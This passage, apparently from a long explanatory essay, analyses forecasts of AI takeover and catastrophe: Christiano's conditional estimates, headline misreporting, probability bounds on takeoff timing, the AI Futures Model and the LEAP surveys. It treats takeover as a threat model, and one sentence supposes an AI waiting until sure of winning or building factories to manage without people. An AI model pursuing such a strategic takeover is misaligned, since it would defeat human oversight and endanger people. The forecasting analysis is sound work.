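where the probability of superintelligence has to be unconditional, like the 10%. Christiano didn't give that number. But suppose also that superintelligence is no likelier in worlds where developers slow down than in worlds where they don't. Its unconditional probability is then an average of 1/3 and something no higher than 1/3. The result can't be more than 1/3, so the ratio can't be less than 30%.

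The probability of takeover given superintelligence could be as high as 100%. A takeover that requires superintelligence can't be more likely than superintelligence, but the two could be equally likely, in which case superintelligence would always lead to takeover. The table shows three sets of beliefs, each consistent with all of Christiano's one-year statements.

| Chance that developers don't slow down | Superintelligence if they do slow down | Superintelligence overall | Takeover, given superintelligence |
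|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 7% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

His answer would be 30% only if he thought slowing down would not lower the chance of superintelligence within the year, which is hard to believe of somebody who recommends slowing down. If he thinks it would lower the chance at all, his answer is above 30%. He also told Patel that people would quite likely lose control of their AI systems during a rapid intelligence explosion. That isn't a forecast of takeover, but it makes a figure near the floor less plausible.

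The same remark gives some reason to doubt that a takeover needs superintelligence. He said control could fail "at some point during that process", which might be before the systems are superintelligent. If weaker AI could take over, some or all of the 10% might cover scenarios without superintelligence, and the floor would fall to zero.

The assumption about slowing down is less safe than it looks. A slowdown would presumably delay superintelligence, but developers might slow down because their systems had become alarmingly capable. In that case a slowdown would be a sign that superintelligence was close, and superintelligence within the year could be more likely with a slowdown than without one. Suppose there is an even chance of a slowdown, and superintelligence is 50% likely if one happens. The overall probability of superintelligence is then about 42%, and the ratio is 24%. If a slowdown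 were almost certain, and superintelligence were almost certain given a slowdown, the floor would fall to about 10%.

Calculating only for worlds without a slowdown would avoid the mismatch, since Christiano described both events in those worlds. If "significantly more than a 10% risk" meant 20%, the chance of takeover given superintelligence and no slowdown would be 60%. This still assumes that takeover requires superintelligence, and that "full speed ahead" describes the same worlds as "the current development trajectory, if we do not slow". The two phrases may describe different worlds, because the current trajectory may include precautions that developers going full speed would drop.

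The 10% figure is imprecise, because "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" indicates only which of two round numbers is closer. The phrase fits 6% or 15% about as well, and the floor would then be 18% or 45%. It would be better to ask Christiano directly how likely a takeover is by November 2027 if superintelligence has arrived by then.

### One year and three years

Subtracting the 10% risk for one year from the 50% risk for three years also does not give a valid 40% risk for the second and third years, because the two figures assume different conditions. The 50% assumes development at full speed, and at full speed the first-year risk is already significantly more than 10%. A first-year risk of 20% would leave 30 percentage points for the second and third years, and a first-year risk of 30% would leave 20.

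The unconditional risk for those two years is even less certain. The three-year risk must be at least the 10% given for one year, and at most 50% if slowing down doesn't make takeover more likely, so the second and third years could add anything from 0 to 40 percentage points. Christiano narrowed this range in two remarks, but neither includes a number. Wells reports him saying that "much of the risk is further out" than the next year. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that "even with realistic policy responses, the risk remains exceptionally high".

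In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, all things considered. He made both forecasts in September 2026 and attached no conditions to either. A loss of control within one year is also a loss of control within three, so subtracting the forecasts implies an 11% chance that it happens in the second or third year. If the first year passed without it, the probability for the next two would be 11 divided by 96, or about 11.5%.

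Mixing forecasts from the two months brings the problem back. Subtracting November's 10% from September's 15% leaves only 5% for the later years, but by November he had evidently become more worried about all three years. The 10% should instead be subtracted from an unconditional three-year forecast made in November, which he did not give. The apparent rise in the one-year risk from 4% to 10% is also approximate, because the periods start two months apart and he spoke of "loss of control" in September and "takeover" in November, though he seems to mean much the same by both.

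### What the headlines changed

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) is unusually careful in warning that the one-year and three-year figures cover different periods and that the three-year figure is conditional. But even its headline changes the condition. "If labs fail to take proactive steps" describes companies that do nothing special about the risk, whereas Christiano was talking about building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". A company could fail to take proactive steps while moving at an ordinary pace, and he gave no number for that case.

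Other reports changed or left out different parts of the forecasts. The headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) presents a comparison of two round numbers as an estimate, although the article gives the full quotation and the conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition on the coin flip but leaves out the three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a "high risk" of takeover within three years without giving a number or a condition.

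The worst distortion is in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). It opens by suggesting that people's odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss. This cuts three years to about one, drops the condition, and makes the coin flip a best case, when Christiano had offered it as the result of the most reckless path. The article quotes the condition in full a few lines later.

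Wilkins then says Christiano gave a 20% chance that within a year "you are dead or enslaved". As Dellinger had reported, this forecast came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Within a day, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал repeated the misattribution in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026). One person could coherently hold both this forecast and Christiano's own 10%, because Shlegeris's event is wider than takeover. It includes "collateral damage" that stops people from going about life normally, such as a major war or the release of a biological weapon.

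A remark that contained no percentage also changed when others repeated it. Christiano told his audience that "for most people in this room", the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident. The headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) replaces the people in a Toronto lecture hall with "you". The subtitle of Wells' article makes a stronger claim, that "AI will probably kill most of us". The most likely cause of death need not be probable, since it only has to be more likely than each other cause separately. For example, heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States, but most Americans die of something else.

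## From arrival dates to takeoff speed and dated catastrophe

A forecaster who gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year has drawn a cumulative curve, which never falls and gives much more information than a single date. But if she draws a second curve, for superintelligence or for a catastrophe, the two curves still don't show which AGI dates go with which dates for the second event.

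Most forecasters publish only a few points on the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave three dates for the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is AI that the leading AI company would rather keep using for coding than keep its human software engineers. All three forecasters assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

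| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The middle column gives the medians. A "best guess" may be the median, the mode (the single most likely year) or the mean (the average over all possible dates), and these can be years apart. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, their scenario of superhuman AI, in 2027 because they considered that year the most likely, although their medians were later. Lifland's mean is also later than his median. His median for the Automated Coder is January 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070, so his mean can't be earlier than 2032.

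### Two curves at once

F(*s*) is the chance of AGI by the end of year *s*, and G(*t*) is the chance of superintelligence by the end of year *t*. For any two years, these are marginal probabilities, so the Fréchet bounds limit the chance of both AGI by *s* and superintelligence by *t*. For whole curves, these limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. With two dates, a single joint distribution can reach the upper bound for every pair of years by giving both dates the same rank, so that the worlds with the earliest AGI also have the earliest superintelligence. Another joint distribution reaches the lower bound for every pair by matching the earliest AGI with the latest superintelligence.

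Bartl, Kupper and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal and Dependence Uncertainty*, warn that in finance these bounds are often too wide to be useful. They also show how knowing the joint probability at one point narrows the bounds at others. Suppose a forecaster gives 52% to AGI by 2029, 60% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to superintelligence by 2035. Her probability that AGI arrives by 2029 and superintelligence by 2035 could be anywhere from 2% to 50%. Suppose she also gives 45% to AGI by 2030 and superintelligence by 2035 both happening. Moving the AGI deadline back to 2029 excludes only the cases where AGI arrives during 2030, which have a probability of 8%, so her joint probability with the 2029 deadline must be between 37% and 45%.

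### Why medians can't be subtracted

Subtracting the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence can give a badly wrong estimate of how long takeoff will last. Suppose AGI comes in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and superintelligence in 2030, 2040 or 2042, each with a probability of one third. The medians are 2030 and 2040, so the subtraction gives ten years.

Suppose also that superintelligence can't come before AGI. Then there are four ways to match the dates one to one, and every other joint distribution is a weighted mixture of them.

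| Superintelligence if AGI comes in 2028 | If in 2030 | If in 2040 | Gaps in years | Median gap | Chance of no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 2042 | 2, 10, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2040 | 2030 | 2042 | 12, 0, 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2030 | 2042 | 2040 | 2, 12, 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2042 | 2030 | 2040 | 14, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The median gap is two years in three of these cases and zero in the other. No mixture of them has a median gap of ten years either, so the subtraction here gives an answer the forecaster can't coherently hold. The chance that AGI and superintelligence arrive in the same year can be anything from zero to two thirds.

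The mean gap is the same in every row because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, however the dates are matched. The three gaps always add up to 14 years, so they average about 4.7. The mean dates, about 2032.7 for AGI and 2037.3 for superintelligence, differ by the same amount.

Forecasters rarely publish mean dates, and many could not, because anyone who gives even a small chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean. The median stays finite as long as that chance is below 50%, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

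If the gap between two events is fixed, adding it to the median date of the first gives the median date of the second. Lifland once got his median for AGI by adding a year to his median for an earlier coding milestone. This is exact if he was certain the gap would be one year, but only a rough approximation if he thought it could be a month or a decade.

Changes in medians are no better as evidence about takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks also became earlier by about a year and a half. The gap between them therefore hardly changed, even though he assumed a slightly faster takeoff in the same update.

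### What two curves do show about the gap

The two curves limit the length of the gap but don't determine it. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2030 and 35% to superintelligence by 2033. She must then give at least 25% to AGI arriving by 2030 and superintelligence not arriving by 2033, which would make the gap longer than three years. Other pairs of years three years apart may give a higher minimum for the probability of such a gap, and the highest minimum applies.

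The same reasoning gives a floor for short gaps. If superintelligence arrives by year *t*, and AGI did not arrive before year *t* − *d*, the gap is at most *d* years. Putting the two floors together, for dates in whole years, gives

max over *t* of [G(*t*) − F(*t* − *d* − 1)] ≤ P(gap ≤ *d*) ≤ 1 − max over *t* of [F(*t* − *d*) − G(*t*)].

These are the Makarov bounds. Andrey Kolmogorov asked how far the separate distributions of two variables limit the distribution of their sum. Makarov and Rüschendorf solved the problem independently in 1982, according to Zhang and Richardson's *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024). The bounds extend easily to a difference, as *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) points out, because subtracting a number is the same as adding its negative.

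Medical statisticians use the bounds because a randomized trial poses the same problem as two date curves. The trial shows how one group of patients does with a drug and how a similar group does without it. Nobody is in both groups, so the trial can't show how much any individual benefits.

In the three-date example, the Makarov bounds put the chance of a gap of at most two years between one third and two thirds. The lower bound comes from either of two sets of worlds, each with a probability of one third. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the gap can't be more than two years, because AGI can't arrive before 2028. The same is true if AGI arrives in 2040, because superintelligence arrives by 2042. The formula counts only one set because both could be the same worlds, with superintelligence in 2030 and AGI in 2040.

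But that would put superintelligence ten years before AGI. If this is impossible, the two sets don't overlap, so their probabilities add, and the chance of a gap of at most two years is exactly two thirds. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) makes the general point that the Makarov bounds are often too wide to be informative, and that ruling out one order can raise the lower bound. Readers of AI forecasts can nearly always rule out superintelligence before AGI, since that order would make little sense under most definitions.

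The answer depends on the exact wording of the question. In the example, the chance of a gap of *at most* two years is exactly two thirds, but the chance of a gap of *less than* two years can be anything from zero to two thirds. Zhang and Richardson trace several errors in the statistical literature to mistakes of this kind. They also prove that each end of the range is reached by some joint distribution when at least one of the quantities is discrete, as dates in whole years are.

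The joint distribution that reaches the Makarov ceiling can differ from one gap length to another. In the example, the highest possible chance of no gap is two thirds, and that of a gap of at most ten years is 100%. No forecaster could hold both beliefs, because if two thirds of the cases had no gap, the remaining third would need an average gap of about 14 years to keep the overall mean at 4.7 years. So a reader can use the ceiling to check one statement about takeoff at a time, but can't treat the ceilings for all gap lengths together as one person's forecast.

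### A catastrophe without a date

The forecaster who started this discussion named 2033 as her best guess for AGI and, in another interview, gave a one in four chance of catastrophe. Suppose 2033 is her median, so she sees a 50% chance of AGI by the end of that year, and suppose the catastrophe requires AGI. How likely does she think a catastrophe is by the end of 2033?

If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AGI will ever cause a catastrophe, she can't give more than 25% to one by 2033, because the undated forecast already includes that period. For earlier years, the limit may be lower, because AGI has to arrive before it can cause a catastrophe. If she gives 10% to AGI by 2029, she can't give more than 10% to a catastrophe by then. In general, her probability of a catastrophe by a given year can't exceed 25% or her probability of AGI by that year, whichever is lower.

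Her forecasts don't set a minimum above zero for the probability of catastrophe by any given year, because all of the catastrophes could happen after 2033, or after 2133. Even someone who was certain of AGI by 2033 and 99.9% sure of catastrophe could consistently expect no catastrophe before 2050.

Her forecasts leave out the lag between AGI and the catastrophe. The full calculation is

P(catastrophe by *t*) = sum over *s* of P(AGI in *s*) × P(catastrophe by *t* | AGI in *s*),

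where *s* runs over the years up to *t*. Suppose she spreads her 50% evenly over the five years from 2029 to 2033, is sure AGI will arrive eventually, and thinks it brings a 25% risk whenever it comes. Here is her probability of catastrophe by the end of 2033 for three possible lags:

| Time from AGI to catastrophe | Catastrophe by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|
| Less than a year, and within the same calendar year | 12.5% |
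| Three years | 5% |
| Ten years | 0% |

With a three-year lag, only AGI in 2029 or 2030 leaves time for a catastrophe by 2033. A 20% chance of AGI in those years and a 25% risk of catastrophe from it give a 5% chance. Even if catastrophe followed AGI immediately, the chance would be 12.5%, half of the "one in four by 2033" attributed to her. To reach 25%, she would have to think that AGI by 2033 brings a 50% risk, that later AGI brings none, and that every catastrophe happens before 2034. If 2033 was her most likely year for AGI instead of her median, her chance of AGI by then could be well below 25%, which would make a 25% chance of catastrophe by then impossible.

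Even though superintelligence would be powerful, the lag between its arrival and a catastrophe might not be short. An AI might wait until it was sure of winning, or need years to build the factories and machines that would let it manage without people.

Even a loose limit on the time between powerful AI's arrival and a catastrophe can imply a minimum probability of catastrophe by a given date. In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built. If someone shares that forecast and gives 90% to powerful AI by 2040, cases where it arrives later can account for at most 10 of the 20 percentage points. The remaining points, at least 10, must come from cases where it arrives by 2040 and most humans die within ten years, so this forecaster must give at least 10% to most humans dying by 2050.

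Some statements about catastrophe have the opposite defect, giving a date but no probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano as predicting "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months", where "potential" is compatible with almost any probability. Christiano's own forecast of about 10% within a year gives both, and it can be interpreted without an AGI date.

### Lifland's forecasts by arrival period

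In 2022 Lifland noticed that surveys had covered the risk from AI and the date of AGI, but none he knew of had covered how the risk depends on the date. He posted his own conditional forecasts and invited others to give theirs. The figures below are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Catastrophe, given arrival then | Both |
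|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total of 50.45% agrees with the overall risk of about 50% he had already stated. The multiplication doesn't assume independence, because each row uses the risk for that arrival period instead of the overall risk.

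The first two rows give a probability of about 5.5% that AGI arrives before 2030 and a catastrophe also happens at some time. His marginals alone, 9% for AGI before 2030 and about 50% for catastrophe, would have allowed any joint probability from zero to 9%.

They do not give a probability for a catastrophe before 2030. If the catastrophe requires AGI, that probability is at most 5.5%, and it could be lower because some or all of the catastrophes counted in the 5.5% could come later. For example, AGI in 2028 followed by a catastrophe in 2045 belongs in the second row. The catastrophes in the last row, which have a 17.1% probability, must happen after 2060 because AGI doesn't arrive until then, so his probability of a catastrophe by 2060 was at most 33.35%.

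Lifland thought AGI would be slightly more dangerous if it arrived early. In about 10% of worlds, he expected ordinary safety work to be enough whatever the date. In another 20%, he expected hard technical work to succeed without much help from governments, and more time would help mainly by letting the field of AI safety grow. In a further 20%, coordination to slow AI down would also be needed, and he was unsure whether a later date would make that easier.

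If he had kept these conditional forecasts, a change of dates alone would have altered his overall risk only a little. Moving all of his AGI probability into the years before 2030 would have raised that risk from about 50% to 60%. His dates have since moved much earlier, but he may well have changed the conditional forecasts too, so 60% is not an estimate of his current view.

### Simulating whole trajectories

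A forecaster can avoid most of these difficulties by forecasting complete histories instead of separate dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues do this with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains in three stages.

The first stage runs up to the Automated Coder. The December 2025 version of the model extended a trend, measured by the evaluator METR, in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for the trend becoming steeper. The second stage runs from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace all of a project's human researchers. Its length depends mainly on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. It may reach Top-Expert-Dominating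 AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

Many of the quantities in the model are uncertain, so the forecasters give a range of values for each. The computer draws one value for every quantity, runs the three stages, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats this many times with new draws. An earlier model that also covered takeoff worked in much the same way, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 such draws.

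Every run has a date for each milestone it reaches, so the runs together form a joint distribution. Anyone with the runs can count how many have an Automated Coder by 2028 and superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, or check how long takeoff lasts in the runs with early arrival.

In the forecasters' model, early arrival and fast takeoff go together. The forecasters measured how quickly AI's speedup of research doubles once AI does all of the research. With Lifland's settings, each doubling took at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Takeoff at that rate is as aggressive as in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*. Early arrival and fast takeoff go together partly because some settings make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder milestone. The forecasters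 had also chosen to link the settings for coding progress with those for research taste.

A simpler calculation shows a similar link between when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. In *AI 2027*, takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, lasts for most of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, so the single assumption of slower progress makes it both later and longer.

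Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link between arrival date and takeoff speed is real. He points out that if AGI takes longer, companies will have far more computing power by the time it arrives, and takeoff could be extremely fast, which would reverse the pattern. The simulation gives a definite joint distribution, but that distribution depends partly on a disputed judgement about the link.

Forecasters can also lose the joint distribution again when they adjust a model's results by hand to reach their final views. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for model errors and data shortages. Separately, he raised the chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Both adjustments may be sensible, but they don't show how likely he thinks a fast takeoff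 is if the Automated Coder arrives by 2028.

In August 2026, Halstead found a better way, which was to adjust the runs themselves, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he randomly assigned each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. To allow for delays that the model might miss, he gave a quarter of the runs a minimum takeoff length of six months. He also thought the model was too confident about early arrival. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, while he gave 60%. He therefore reweighted the runs so that their dates matched his forecast, and each run with an Automated Coder by January 2030 counted about six sevenths as much as before.

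He then took his TED-AI forecast from the reweighted runs. If the runs with early arrival also tend to have fast takeoff, giving them less weight makes fast takeoff less likely too. He still has a joint distribution, which Lifland's separate adjustments don't provide.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even in its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

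They responded by discarding the runs that didn't match. Among the runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2, the date moved later, because the remaining runs had usually been accelerating less sharply than the others. Discarding runs conditions the forecast on evidence, which changes the dates of all later milestones along with the SAR date. A forecaster with only separate curves could not update the dates together like this.

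The update also used several simple extrapolations, most of which put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. After weighing everything, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from one milestone to the other. METR's evidence is about AI doing AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will soon automate this research, but think that progress in other fields will then have to wait for data from outside AI research. Someone with that view can move the SAR date two years earlier without shortening the gap that follows. In the AI Futures Model, a faster approach to SAR usually means a shorter gap, but METR's report gives no independent reason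 to believe this. The objection shows only that the evidence for an early SAR doesn't settle the length of the gap, not that the gap will be long.

The authors' forecasts imply a minimum probability of a fast takeoff. When they published on November 10, SAR had not arrived. TED-AI would outperform experts at virtually all tasks, presumably including AI research, so it should not come before SAR. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, both milestones must therefore arrive within 14 months of publication. An author who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must then give at least a 50% chance to a gap of less than 14 months between SAR and TED-AI. This is the lower Makarov bound, and it is unusually informative here because the SAR curve was still at zero on November 10.

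Separate arrival forecasts put no useful upper limit on the probability of a fast takeoff. Suppose two forecasters are both certain that SAR will arrive in 2027, and both give a 50% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The first thinks SAR is equally likely to arrive at any point in the year and TED-AI will follow exactly six months later. TED-AI then arrives before 2028 only if SAR arrives in the first half of the year, but this forecaster gives takeoff within a year a 100% chance. The second is sure that SAR will arrive in January, and thinks TED-AI is equally likely to follow by the end of the year or to take another decade, so the second gives takeoff within a year a 50% chance.

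Dividing the two published probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, so he gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, apparently about the same set of forecasts, gives his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as 23%. His chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, given an Automated Coder by then, was therefore at most 46%.

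Much of his doubt could be about when the Automated Coder will arrive rather than how fast takeoff will be. If the Automated Coder arrived in mid-November 2027, a two-month takeoff would still miss the deadline. His 23% is a lower bound on his probability of getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in less than 17 months, because the Automated Coder had not arrived when he made the forecast in mid-August 2026. To learn his actual probability, someone would have to ask him how likely TED-AI is within 17 months of the Automated Coder's arrival, whenever that is.

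## Asking for conditional probabilities

A question with an "if" in it can supply what separate probabilities and dates leave out. For two events, three answers complete the table: P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A). Here it is for the example expert if she puts catastrophe at 25% with AGI by 2030 and at 12.5% without it:

| | Catastrophe before 2100 | No catastrophe before 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
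| **AGI by 2030** | 60% × 25% = 15% | 45% | 60% |
| **No AGI by 2030** | 40% × 12.5% = 5% | 35% | 40% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The two products add up to her overall 20%, the same weighted mean as for Ada and Ben. In general form, this is the law of total probability:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

It works for any number of cases, provided that exactly one of them has to happen.

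Since three answers are enough, a fourth serves as a check. If the expert had said 25% with early AGI, 20% without it and 20% overall, the formula would give 23%, and at least one of her four numbers would have to change. Some conflicts are visible without arithmetic, because the overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones. Answers of 30% with early AGI, 25% without it and 20% overall are incoherent, whatever probability she gives early AGI.

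The formula also works backwards. Someone who gives P(B) and both conditional probabilities has implied a value for P(A):

P(A) = (P(B) − P(B|not A)) / (P(B|A) − P(B|not A)).

For the expert this is 7.5 divided by 12.5, or 60%. The method is unreliable when the two conditional probabilities are close. If they were 21% and 19%, raising the overall probability from 20% to 20.5% would raise the implied chance of early AGI from 50% to 75%, and few people can tell 20% from 20.5%.

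### Two-part date questions

Someone who thinks AGI may never arrive can't easily say when it will. Surveys often deal with this by first asking how likely AGI is before some distant deadline, then asking for the date if it happens. Readers often miss that the second answer is conditional on AGI arriving.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI in two parts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For one person who gave exactly these answers, the overall chances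 are:

| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, not 50%. Her overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The heading above the results leaves out the condition and refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, so someone with those answers gives AGI by 2047 a 40% chance.

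The event is also narrower than "AGI arrives". More than half of the LEAP panelists must agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. A forecaster could expect such a system to exist some years before a majority of the panel recognizes it.

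Changing the deadline would change the forecaster's median year for AGI "if it comes", even if her beliefs stayed the same. Suppose another survey set no deadline, and she thought AGI was 95% likely to come eventually. Her median would then be the year by which she gives AGI a 47.5% chance of arriving (half of 95%), which is around 2056. The two surveys could therefore report medians six years apart.

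The 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 comes from LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, which used the same format. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying each by 62% gives the chances implied for someone with those answers, which are 31% by 2035 and 15.5% by 2031. The same wave also produced a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast is unconditional, so it needs no multiplication, although it reads almost like the conditional 50% for 2035.

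### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave also asked for the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, meaning the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Panelists answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

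| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert evidently leans towards Ada's view of early AGI. Panelists of all outlooks said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

The 10% is only roughly a probability of catastrophe given AGI. The 2% is certainly not a probability of catastrophe without AGI, because the slow scenario describes AI in 2030 and allows AGI to arrive in 2040 or 2060. Some of the 2% presumably comes from AGI that arrives after 2030.

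A reader who wants an overall probability might average 2% and 10% and get 6%. This would be right only if slow and rapid progress were equally likely and nothing lay between them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and economists on average gave these 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. With those weights, and *m* for the risk under moderate progress, the overall risk by 2100 is

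38.6% × 2% + 47.4% × *m* + 14.0% × 10%.

If *m* is between 2% and 10%, the total is between 3.1% and 6.9%. The calculation takes its weights from one group and its risks from another, so the result may not match what anyone in either survey believes. LEAP's panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability than these economists did. But in one question about rapid progress, LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose that scenario, which is not a probability, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out.

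An unconditional forecast may not show a serious risk that the forecaster sees under certain conditions. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that four or more would be authoritarian. Someone who agrees with that 25% and thinks rapid progress has a 14% chance must put the overall chance of four or more at 3.5% or higher, which is compatible with a best guess of two.

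### Turning the condition around

P(B|A) and P(A|B) are different quantities, and either can be large while the other is small. The expert gives a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030. But 15 of her 20 percentage points of catastrophe come from worlds with AGI by 2030, so if she learned only that there would be a catastrophe, she would be 75% sure that AGI had arrived by then. Bayes' rule connects the two:

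P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B).

Reports of LEAP's results are easy to misread in this way. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's AI-related forecast by their forecast for any cause and got a median of 67%, compared with roughly 30% for slow progress. The 67% is the probability that AI is involved if there is a catastrophe. Somebody who remembers only "two-thirds" and "catastrophic risk from AI" could easily mistake it for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, which was 10%.

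The same goes for forecasts of causes. When asked what would cause a major harm event, panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They put deliberate weaponization of AI in a lower tier. This ranks causes by P(cause | harm event), which depends on both how common a cause is and how likely it is to lead to such an event. A rare cause can therefore rank low even if it nearly always leads to disaster.

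Rapid progress may similarly account for a minority of catastrophes even though it is the most dangerous scenario. With the economists' weights, it contributes 1.4 percentage points (14% of 10%) to an overall risk of 3.1–6.9%. If a catastrophe happened, the chance that it followed rapid progress would be 20–45%.

### Whether people disagree about AI or its effects

When two people give different unconditional forecasts, they may disagree about how likely a condition is, about what follows from it, or both. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to tell these apart. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast economic outcomes both unconditionally and under each scenario. The survey took respondents about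 eight hours on average.

The researchers checked that the scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional ones. They contacted anyone whose answers failed and invited corrections. For economists' forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to 2030, even the group medians fit together:

| | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
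|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 3.3% |
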